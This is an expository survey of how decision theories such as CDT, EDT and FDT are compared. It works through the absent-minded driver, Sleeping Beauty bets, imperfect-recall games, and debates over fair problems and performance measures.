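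*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) leaves open whether it is meaningful to ask what would follow from a contradictory statement. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Supporters of FDT can't easily dismiss such reasoning, because they need it in the ordinary Newcomb's problem too. If an agent's decision function returns "two boxes", supposing that it returns "one box" is supposing something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT agents need to answer only a narrow range of these questions, such as how a prediction would change if their function had a different output.

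Even if we can make sense of the impossible universe, we may not want to care about it. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4 and says that it would have paid $10,000 if the answer had been 5. An agent who has always known the answer would never have accepted a bet on 5, so she has no earlier plan that tells her to pay. A sufficiently powerful AI might find the 10,000th digit of pi just as obvious. If it should pay when Omega's offer depends on whether that digit is odd, the only reason is that someone less capable, perhaps its programmer, once gave the digit a 50% chance of being odd.

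One commenter on the forum post gives a principled reason for treating the digit and the coin differently. UDT starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When the agent sees the coin, she learns which of these worlds she is in, and her policy can still earn money in the others. When she calculates the digit, she learns that some of the worlds were never possible, so her policy can't earn anything in them. The commenter tentatively concludes that she shouldn't pay.

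Another commenter thinks the answer depends on the question. A programmer who doesn't know the digit and is deciding what kind of AI to write should probably write one that pays. An agent who knows the digit and is deciding which decision theory to follow has a much harder problem. Greene's test population gives the agent a reason to refuse. Its members have unlimited power to calculate, so they all know that the 10,000th digit is 8, and those who pay end up $100 poorer. Greene also allows populations whose members share the agent's limitations. If they face random digits that they can't calculate, those who pay gain about $4,950 on average.

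## Counting an observation that occurs more than once

An agent who loses their memory or is copied can make the same observation twice in one history, or complete run of the problem. The proof that scoring before and after an observation selects the same policy doesn't cover this case. To average over everyone who made the observation, an evaluator has to choose whether to count histories or occurrences, meaning the separate moments when somebody makes the observation.

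### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches the second he won't remember passing the first.

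He can't plan to leave only at the second exit, because he won't know when he is there. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his ex ante score is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which scores 4/3. He has to randomize at the exits rather than in the bar. Tossing a coin at each exit scores 1.25, but tossing one in the bar to choose between always leaving and always continuing scores only 0.5. An agent who remembers everything can do equally well either way. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains that this equivalence fails for agents who forget, so it has them randomize separately after each observation.

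Suppose 900 drivers follow the best plan. All of them reach the first exit, where 300 leave and get 0. The other 600 reach the second exit, where 200 leave and get 4, and 400 drive on and get 1.

| | Chance that a driver at an exit is at the first one | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting histories | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Counting occurrences | 3/5 | 1.60 |

If we count occurrences, there are 1,500 arrivals at an exit, 900 of them at the first. If we count histories, each driver has a total weight of one, and a driver who reaches both exits contributes half to each. The first exit then has a weight of 300 + 300 = 600 out of 900. The average result is higher when we count occurrences because we count the drivers who reach both exits twice, and they do better than the others.

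In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their review of other economists' replies, Piccione and Rubinstein report an odd consequence that Grove and Halpern noticed. In the bar, a driver who counts occurrences would consider a payoff of 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip. At an exit he would refuse the same offer, although he always knew he would reach one.

### What the driver's choice controls

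Suppose the driver has been following the best plan and reconsiders it at an exit. He counts occurrences, so he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that this is the first exit. What he should do depends on whether his choice fixes what he does at both exits or only at this one.

If he is choosing a new probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, its score is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

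This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. But drivers who always continue with probability 1/3 average only 1, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

The calculation goes wrong because it combines two policies. Switching to 1/3 lowers the average result from 4/3 to 1 for a driver at the first exit and raises it from 2 to 3 for a driver at the second. The gain outweighs the loss only because so many drivers reach the second exit by continuing with probability 2/3 at the first. If the driver updates his credence to match the new policy, he will want to change his policy again. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an ex ante score of about 1.19.

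Now suppose his choice fixes only what he does at this exit, and he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Leaving is worth 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first, so its expected value is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second exit. At the first, it gives him a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up in the motel, so it is worth 2 on average. Its expected value is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since leaving and continuing are equally good, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

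Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the three consider this second calculation the only correct one, because a driver can determine his action only where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should then think his present choice is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. This disagreement is much like the dispute between CDT and EDT, with the driver's other self in place of the predictor.

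The economist Itzhak Gilboa went further and treated the driver as two people, either of whom might be the first to reach an exit. In one equilibrium, one always leaves and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues comes first, so their average payoff is 2. The real driver can't do this, because he has no way to know which of the two people he is.

A follower of EDT would treat his choice as evidence about both exits. He would also let his credence depend on the policy he is considering, which avoids the mistake of combining two policies. If he counts histories, his score for each policy then equals V(p), because every trip counts once however many exits it includes. The table shows the policy each kind of driver would settle on, with its ex ante score.

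| | Counts occurrences | Counts histories |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (his choice fixes only this exit) | Continue with probability 0.667, worth 1.333 | Continue with probability 0.743, worth 1.316 |
| EDT (his choice is evidence about both) | Continue with probability 0.528, worth 1.275 | Continue with probability 0.667, worth 1.333 |

To get the best ex ante score, a driver therefore has to count occurrences when following CDT and histories when following EDT.

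### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

The driver receives one payoff per trip, but in other problems an agent may receive a payoff each time she makes the observation. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made well known among philosophers in 2000, a researcher puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday, tosses a fair coin and wakes her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, she then sleeps through the rest of the experiment. If it landed tails, the researcher gives her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wakes her again on Tuesday. The question is how confident she should be that the coin landed tails when she wakes up without knowing what day it is.

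"Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 2/3 (and so 1/3 for heads), because she can't distinguish the three possible wakings and two of them follow tails. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that long-run frequencies don't settle the question. If Beauty guesses tails at every waking, she will be right in two-thirds of her guesses but in only half of the experiments.

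Suppose someone offers her a ticket at every waking, and each ticket pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If a ticket costs x dollars and she always buys it, she loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. We can either add up her winnings in each history or average them over its wakings.

Adding: ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

Averaging: ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

The fair price is 2/3 of a dollar if we add and 1/2 if we average. At 60 cents, always buying the ticket gains 10 cents if we add and loses 10 cents if we average. Both are ex ante scores, so we can't choose between them by evaluating her policy on Sunday. If all the money goes into one bank account and she wants as much of it as possible, we should add.

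On Sunday, a single ticket would be worth only 50 cents to her. She can reasonably pay more when she wakes up because she gets more chances to buy the ticket when it is going to win. Aumann, Hart and Perry give a similar example in *The Forgetful Passenger*. A $30 lottery ticket has a one-in-four chance of paying $100, so buying one at the start of a journey loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every stop gains an average of $5 per journey, because he makes more stops on journeys when the tickets win.

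If Beauty wants the largest total, the pairing of theories and counting methods is the same as for the driver. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT will both pay up to 2/3 of a dollar per ticket. The thirder values each ticket separately at 2/3. The halfer gives tails a probability of only 1/2 but expects to win twice if the coin landed tails.

The other two combinations lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that exploits a halfer who values each bet separately. In Beauty's case, she wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts the bet at every waking. But after tails she accepts it twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake. She counts the second waking both in her credence and in her winnings, so she will pay up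 to 80 cents for the ticket. If she buys it at 75 cents, she loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

### How the agent's values can settle the count

Armstrong's "anthropic decision theory" determines what Beauty should do without settling what she should believe when she wakes up. It uses only the chances of heads and tails, her values, and the fact that her identical selves will make the same choice. On Sunday she would want her later selves to follow the policy that best serves her values, so they should follow it. The most she should pay depends on those values.

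| What Beauty wants | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Money for a cause | 2/3 |
| The largest total welfare over all her wakings | 2/3 |
| The highest average welfare over her wakings | 1/2 |
| Only her own welfare, identified by her body | 2/3 |
| Only her own welfare, identified by her psychology | 1/2 |

The last two rows are easier to understand in a version with copies. Suppose nobody exists before the toss. Heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chances, and tails creates both. The two women are identical except for their names. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, the cases where heads creates only Snow White don't matter to her. She loses x with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, so her break-even price is 2/3. But if she identifies with whichever woman exists after heads, she loses x with probability 1/2, and her break-even price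 falls to 1/2.

This version has no Sunday self to make plans, so Armstrong needs further principles. One is that agents should choose the same way in two problems with the same choices, chances and results, however the problems came about. Another of Armstrong's principles treats the choices of selfish copies as linked, and a follower of CDT could reject it.

The average also depends on whose welfare we include. If Beauty averages over her own wakings and one bystander who doesn't bet, her highest price rises from 50 to about 57 cents. With ten bystanders it is about 65 cents, and it approaches 2/3 of a dollar as we add more. Halfers have a related difficulty, because their probabilities depend on which observers they think they might have been.

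Armstrong's approach works well when the agent's values already rank complete histories. If we know how much she values winning twice after tails, we can calculate the ex ante score without a separate rule for counting wakings. But someone who has never lost her memory or met a copy of herself may not have values that specific. Armstrong thinks that selfishness in particular is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. The theory also leaves open how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed tails. Armstrong accepts this and argues that probability is the wrong tool for these cases.

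### When an agent can reach the best policy

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, as with the driver's plan, a policy with the best ex ante score is always stable for an agent who counts occurrences and treats her choice as fixing only the present act. "Stable" means that if she expects to follow the policy, she never has a reason to depart from it. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out the matching result for EDT combined with counting histories. If no observation can occur twice in one history, the two kinds of stability are the same.

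However, a stable policy need not be the best one. Suppose we change the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 3 for driving on. He should always drive on. But if he follows CDT and expects to leave at every exit, he concludes that he is at the first. Continuing would only take him to the second exit, where he expects to leave and get nothing, so he leaves now and gets 1. If he follows EDT, he sees that continuing at both exits is worth 3.

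EDT can also lead to the worse outcome when the observations differ. For example, someone visits a red room and then a blue room, forgetting the first visit before the second. She wins $10 if she presses the right button in both rooms, $1 if she presses the left button in both, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press left in one room, she should press left in the other. To be sure of the $10, she would need to choose her responses to both rooms together, as policy-level theories recommend.

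Tewolde and colleagues explain these results mathematically. The ex ante score is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses, like 4p − 3p² for the driver. A policy is stable for CDT if it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. A policy that is only a local maximum, or even a minimum, can also satisfy these conditions. A policy is stable for EDT if the agent can't raise the score by changing her response to any single observation, however large the change.

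Cooper and colleagues extend the result for CDT using their idea that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time. We can model him as tossing a coin, simulating the agent after tails and filling the opaque box at random after heads. An agent who counts occurrences thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. CDT then values one-boxing at about $332,667 more than two-boxing (1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000).

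If she counted histories instead, she would assign only a 1/4 chance to being the simulation, but she would still one-box. The counting method matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. If he is right 50.07% of the time, one-boxers average $400 more than two-boxers. At that accuracy, a CDT agent will one-box if she counts occurrences and two-box if she counts histories.

This approach works for any problem in which the predictions, or the choices of similar agents, vary smoothly with the agent's own policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these problems the best ex ante policy is always stable for CDT, given suitable beliefs about where the agent might be. But a stable policy can also be the worst one available, as their own example shows. Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each cooperate or defect, and Theodora chooses twice without remembering the first time. The more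 likely Dorothea is to cooperate, the more likely Theodora is to do the same. Dorothea has three stable policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 88% is the best of all her policies and scores 2.19. Always defecting scores 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 36% scores 1.68, the lowest of any policy.

They also prove that the approach doesn't always work when predictions jump, as they would if a predictor filled the box only for people who were certain to one-box. In at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs an agent could have about her location would make the best policy stable for CDT. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent allows for being any exact copy of herself that might exist, thinks her choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in situations that never arise.

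### Recent work on agents that forget

Much recent research avoids the counting problem by excluding cases like the driver's. For example, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many moves have been made, so they can't make the same observation twice in one history, though they may forget other things. Counting histories and counting occurrences therefore give the same answer.

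Other work makes forgetting part of the decision problem. In *Conditional Recall* (2025), a player can take an action that changes what she will later be able to distinguish. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies a negotiator who can't tell which round of offers he is in, so the two sides may delay an agreement they would have reached immediately if he had remembered. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in 1997 that only a model that explained an economic phenomenon could show that imperfect recall matters to economics.

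*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives practical reasons to study such agents. Developers test AI systems in simulations, and the tests are reliable only if a system can't tell a simulation from the real world or remember whether it has already been tested. Other systems use private information that they then have to delete, such as the medical records of people found unsuitable as blood donors.

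Finding the best ex ante policy for an agent that forgets is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every large problem. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems and found that a leading commercial program could find the best policy only in tiny ones. They therefore searched for policies that are stable for CDT, using regret matching, a method that favors actions that would have done better so far. Regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods, and the policies it found scored at least as well. But it guarantees only a stable policy, which can still be a bad one, since Dorothea's worst policy is also stable.

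## Comparing over many problems, and whether a neutral score exists

Tewolde and colleagues tested their methods on 61 problems they had built themselves, and a different collection might have produced a different ranking. Rankings of decision theories may also depend on which problems are chosen. After making all the choices described so far, an evaluator can say which of two algorithms does better in a given problem, but people who call one theory better than another usually mean better in general.

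### Problems, weights and a common scale

An evaluator can rank algorithms over many problems by adding up their scores. If Vᵢ(A) is the score of algorithm A in problem i, and wᵢ is the weight she gives that problem, A's overall score is

S(A) = Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ(A)

She has to decide which problems to include, how to weight them, and how to put their payoffs on a common scale.

In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT finish $979,000 ahead of followers of CDT. In Wells's game with the coin and the light, followers of CDT finish $2,000 ahead. An agent who faces each problem once will earn far more in total by following EDT. If she faces Wells's game 490 times for every Newcomb problem, she will earn more by following CDT.

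If the evaluator doesn't want the problem with the largest prizes to decide the comparison, she could score the worst possible result in each problem as 0 and the best as 1. Results in Newcomb's problem run from $0 to $1,001,000, so EDT's lead becomes 0.978. Results in Wells's game run from −$9,000 to $6,000, so CDT's lead becomes 0.133. Eight games are then enough to put CDT ahead.

| Wells's games per Newcomb problem | Leader in dollars | Leader on the 0-to-1 scale |
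|---|---|---|
| 1 | EDT, by $977,000 | EDT, by 0.84 |
| 10 | EDT, by $959,000 | CDT, by 0.36 |
| 500 | CDT, by $21,000 | CDT, by 65.7 |

The 0-to-1 scale is hard to justify if a single agent faces all the problems. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms has a utility function that measures the strength of those preferences. Under one axiom, continuity, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. Suppose a certain $10,000 is as good for her as a 5% chance of $1,000,000. The million is then worth 20 times as much to her as the $10,000, even though it is 100 times as much money. The evaluator should use her values in every problem.

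However, the problems in the literature are about different people. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, so we can't use preferences alone to compare a hitchhiker's utilities with a gambler's.

Weighting problems by how often people face them puts nearly all the weight on problems where the theories agree. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice whenever events correlate with the agent's action only because the action causes them, as when a student decides whether to study for her exam. Schwarz thinks choices like the one in Newcomb's problem practically never arise in worlds like ours.

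The evaluator could include only problems where the theories disagree, but then she has to choose which ones. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a LessWrong post, observes that people there proposed many of their new theories to correct what they saw as CDT's wrong answers in cases such as Newcomb-like problems, Parfit's hitchhiker and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the last of these, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A test made up of these problems would favor the theories designed to solve them.

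If one theory never did worse than another and sometimes did better, it would come out ahead however we weighted the problems, so we wouldn't need weights or a common scale. Supporters of FDT claim something close to this for FDT, but only for fair problems.

### Which problems are fair

No theory can win every problem if some problems punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", which chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. Schwarz describes a dinner that is unfair in the same way, where supporters of CDT get a five-star menu and supporters of EDT get rotten rat meat.

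Greene therefore excludes "theory-intensional" problems, in which the conditions for reward or punishment make essential reference to the theory the agent follows. He accepts "theory-extensional" problems, in which the conditions refer only to things like what the agent does or what a predictor expects her to do. He compares the excluded problems to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the treatment. Patients on the placebo would do better, but this wouldn't show that the drug doesn't work.

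Newcomb's problem passes Greene's test because the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to one-box. A follower of CDT might have a lifelong habit of leaving small sums of money behind. The usual predictor would foresee that this person will leave the $1,000, and would fill the opaque box. A predictor who only asked people which theory they followed would leave it empty. The second predictor might be right almost as often, since few people have such habits, but that version of the problem would be unfair.

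Greene's test still allows odd cases. Suppose Schwarz serves the five-star menu to guests he predicts will two-box in a Newcomb problem next week. The menu then depends on the guests' choices rather than their decision theories, so the dinner passes the test. Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower condition, under which the outcome may depend only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". This excludes the new dinner, because the guests choose their boxes in a different problem. But if we treat the dinner and the boxes as one long problem, it counts as fair again. A guest who chose the best policy for the whole sequence would two-box if the better dinner was worth more than $979,000 to her.

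Schwarz asks what "depend" means in this condition. If it means that the agent's behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's supporters will call this the right standard. Causal decision theorists will object that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT get more utility in many fair problems, but he thinks it fits FDT too closely to count as independent support.

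### Whether policy-level theories win every fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate. The table tests this claim on five problems. The middle columns give ex ante scores. For the smoking lesion problem, we assume that half of the population has the lesion whatever theory people follow. The last column shows how much better a follower of CDT does than a follower of FDT if we hold the coin tosses and the predictor's past actions fixed.

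| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | CDT's lead over FDT in fixed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 if the box is full, otherwise $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $4,950 | $100 after tails, otherwise $0 |
| Wells's game | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

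FDT never does worse than CDT or EDT on the ex ante score, so no choice of weights could rank it below either. With circumstances held fixed, CDT never does worse than FDT and sometimes does better. CDT and FDT therefore each dominate the other on a measure that their own supporters accept.

For theories that choose the best policy, the ex ante result is almost true by definition. If payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, and she knows the chances involved, every policy π has a single ex ante score V(π). A theory that always picks the policy with the highest V can't score lower than one that sometimes picks another. This proof assumes that V is the right measure, so it won't persuade anyone who prefers a different measure.

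The proof also requires every policy to have a definite score, which may not be true when two agents respond to each other. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. They get what they asked for if the total is $10 or less, and otherwise they get nothing. One player can predict the other perfectly, and the other, knowing this, can ask for $9, which leaves the predictor to choose between $1 and nothing. The post calls it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at prediction.

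The predictor could respond by always asking for $9 herself. This earns $9 from people who settle for what is left and nothing from people who insist on $5. Always asking for $5 earns $5 from both, so asking for $9 is better only if more than five-ninths of the people she meets will settle. But whether they settle may depend on what they expect her to do, and her best policy depends on what she expects them to do. If both players ask for $9, they get nothing. The evaluator has to specify who responds to whom before calculating V.

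In Schwarz's example Procreation, followers of FDT have much worse lives than followers of CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 40, and never existing 0. He gets 40 by following FDT, while a follower of CDT with the same father would get 100.

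One commenter answered that people who follow FDT are more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better here. Which theory does better depends on whose theory we vary. If we vary only the son's theory, the son does better by 60 if he follows CDT. If father and son always follow the same theory, a father who followed CDT would have had no son, and the son of a father who followed FDT is better off by 40 than if he had never existed. Defenders of FDT might say that the first comparison is unfair because the outcome also depends on the father's behavior.

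Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible problem, even if agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and payoffs aren't defined in terms of theories. For agents with limited abilities, he would specify a set of problems, the agent's abilities and a time limit, and then compare each theory's weighted average success. Which theory is better can then depend on the set of problems.

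### Weatherson's signaling game

Weatherson designed a game in which the ranking of two theories depends on a payoff that neither theory uses when they disagree. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed, and earns 1 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. The player's payoffs are in units of utility.

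| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the toss, the demon predicts the player's policy almost perfectly. If he expects her to choose Up after heads and Down after tails, he infers from her choice how the coin landed. If he expects the same choice either way, he learns nothing from it and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if she makes a choice he didn't expect after either result.

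After heads, every theory recommends Up, because Up gives at least 40 and Down always gives 0. The demon knows this. The next table shows what the player can expect after tails.

| Choice after tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

For example, if the demon expected Up, he guesses at random, so choosing Up gives her the average of 40 and 28. If he expected Down but sees Up, he wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, and she gets 40.

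EDT recommends Down, because when the prediction is right, Down yields 44 and Up yields 34. CDT has no single answer, because the better choice is whichever one the demon expected. Weatherson finds four approaches among causal decision theorists. Some follow EDT in such cases, some allow either choice, and some let the answer depend on what the player initially expected to do. Gallow and several others take the fourth approach, which is to add up each row. They recommend Up, because it totals 74 and Down totals 66. Equivalently, choosing Up when the demon expected it gains 12 over the alternative, while choosing Down when he expected it gains only 4.

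A follower of EDT therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always chooses Up, so the demon guesses at random and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. On average, she gets 10 less than the EDT follower after tails but 180 more after heads. Both players choose Up after heads, but the demon can interpret this choice only if the player would have chosen Down after tails.

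If the 400 is replaced with x, the average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x) / 4, while EDT still averages 42. Gallow's theory does better if x is more than 60 and worse if it is less. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when the player has no chance of getting x.

Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Followers of both theories choose by considering only what can still happen, whereas the average over the whole game measures which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand. Weatherson argues that Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game doesn't help here, because after tails both players have the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads and what the demon expected. The result doesn't show that Gallow's theory is correct either, because its followers still do worse than followers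 of EDT in Newcomb's problem.

The argument does not affect policy-level theories. Their followers do consider x after tails, and they choose Up if x is above 60 and Down if x is below 60. The average over the whole game therefore agrees with their choices, but it is also the quantity they were trying to maximize.

### The charge of circularity

Schwarz makes this kind of objection to Ahmed. Ahmed compares people who had the same information, which amounts to scoring choices as EDT does. Schwarz therefore says Ahmed's argument for EDT "has EDT as a premise". Schwarz admits that his own way of sorting cases has no neutral justification either.

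The problem is general because followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all maximize expected utility but disagree about which probabilities to use. An evaluator has the same problem when she asks how much a two-boxer would have received by one-boxing. The answer depends on whether the contents of the box would have been different, and followers of the three theories disagree about that.

Having real people play for real money wouldn't settle this, because the two sides already agree on how much the players would win.

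Caspar Oesterheld argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that choosing a performance measure is probably just as hard as choosing a decision theory, since it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories. We can still reject implausible measures without begging the question. For example, nobody would accept a measure that favors "alphabetical decision theory" by counting how often people choose the first option in the alphabet, because it has nothing to do with what they want. CDT, EDT and policy-level theories are harder to separate because their supporters all measure success by the agent's own utility.

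### Standards that everyone shares

Most people accept the standard that an agent should avoid a sure loss. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* reports that anyone who violates the four axioms of utility theory would accept a "Dutch book", a series of bets guaranteed to lose. But followers of all three theories try to maximize expected utility, so this standard doesn't tell us which theory is right.

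Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that good performance offers very little guidance about how to form beliefs and make decisions. If an agent avoids guaranteed losses, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility according to some prior, but many priors would fit. She can even use a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior and still avoid guaranteed losses, as long as she chooses her plans carefully.

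Clifton and DiGiovanni also consider methods that have worked well in the past. Past success is a good guide only if whatever produced it will continue, and our reasons for expecting this can't all come from past success. If followers of EDT had earned more than everyone else for ten years, we would still have to judge whether the next ten would bring the same mix of problems. They conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on performance. Their examples include Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them.

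Even a guaranteed loss of money need not be a mistake. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a luxury sedan for $10,000 on Monday. On Tuesday he trades it and $5 for a Harley-Davidson, and on Wednesday he trades that and another $5 for a sports car, which he sells on Thursday for $9,995. He has lost $15 but enjoyed driving all three vehicles. An evaluator who counted only his money would wrongly call these trades irrational.

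We can use stricter standards to choose between the theories, but not everyone accepts those standards. In Wells's game, an EDT follower finishes $2,000 behind a CDT follower whichever way the coin lands, which looks like a certain loss. The EDT follower's defenders say that she can't be sure of doing better by looking at the light, because she knows she would then buy the box.

The usual argument for two-boxing relies on another disputed standard, the causal dominance principle, which rules out an act if another would turn out better whatever is true of the things the agent can't influence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells present counterexamples to this principle but still defend two-boxing, using a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

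### Scoring for a purpose

An evaluator may avoid these disputes by saying what the score is for. Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that collects as much utility as possible over its lifetime. Even two-boxers can agree that she should usually build a one-boxer if the predictor will examine the agent after she builds it.

A philosopher who wants to know which theory is correct can exclude unfair problems from the test, but the engineer has to plan for any that her agent might face. Suppose the agent will face transparent Newcomb once, where following FDT instead of CDT would gain it $979,010 on average. It may also meet someone who takes $5,000,000 from any agent that follows FDT. If the chance of this is more than about 20%, she should build an agent that follows CDT, unless she can write an agent that makes FDT's choices by some other method.

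She can also choose what the agent cares about. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. Suppose two clones are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses, because this shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. If she instead cares equally about both sentences, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two when her clone is silent, and leaves it at ten when her clone confesses. Two such agents can therefore get one year each, just as two followers of FDT would.

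But an agent who cares about a stranger as much as herself, and knows the stranger will confess, would be indifferent between confessing and staying silent, even though silence would add five years to her prison sentence. The engineer therefore has to know whom the agent will meet, as well as which decision theory to use.

Engineers with the same clear purpose can still disagree about which design to choose. If a predictor has already forecast which design an engineer will choose and filled the boxes accordingly, she faces Newcomb's problem herself. An engineer who follows CDT will build a two-boxer and one who follows EDT will build a one-boxer, because they disagree about what would happen if they chose a different design.

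### Whether there is a fact about the best theory

TruePath thinks the question of which decision theory is best has no definite answer until someone says what she wants from one, and that once she has said this precisely enough, there is nothing left to debate. On this view, arguing about the best decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language, not the chemical structure of benzene.

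TruePath doesn't claim to prove this. Someone might still discover that competent English speakers had one precise meaning of "better" in mind all along, but according to TruePath, that discovery would tell us nothing important about the world.

A commenter compares decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Alchemists, metalworkers and cooks thought about materials in different ways, each useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that no single account could be best. Modern chemistry then proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. The commenter cites probability theory and Nash equilibrium as discoveries and expects more like them. Another commenter replies that the comparison works only if decision theory has a practical goal, like making useful materials. Most people who argue about decision theory seem to be looking for an independent fact about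 rationality.

TruePath also compares decision theories to models of computation, none of which is the "true" one. A third commenter pointed out that computer scientists can prove that some models are more powerful than others, and expected similar rankings among decision theories. But computer scientists agree on what "more powerful" means. Without similar agreement on what counts as success for a decision theory, the ranking depends on the measure, as in the table where FDT and CDT each dominate the other on a different measure.

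The best answer to TruePath is that a theory could be correct for reasons other than its results. TruePath shows that "more successful" has several meanings, but to conclude that no theory is correct, TruePath must also assume that only success could make one correct. Schwarz notes that standard decision theories rest partly on general arguments, such as proofs that derive expected utility maximization from more basic constraints on preferences and beliefs. He would like Yudkowsky and Soares to say which of the constraints on preferences behind CDT they reject. Someone who thinks Guaranteed Payoffs is true can likewise accept every average in the tables and still think that the agent who sees the bomb should pay $100 for the other box.

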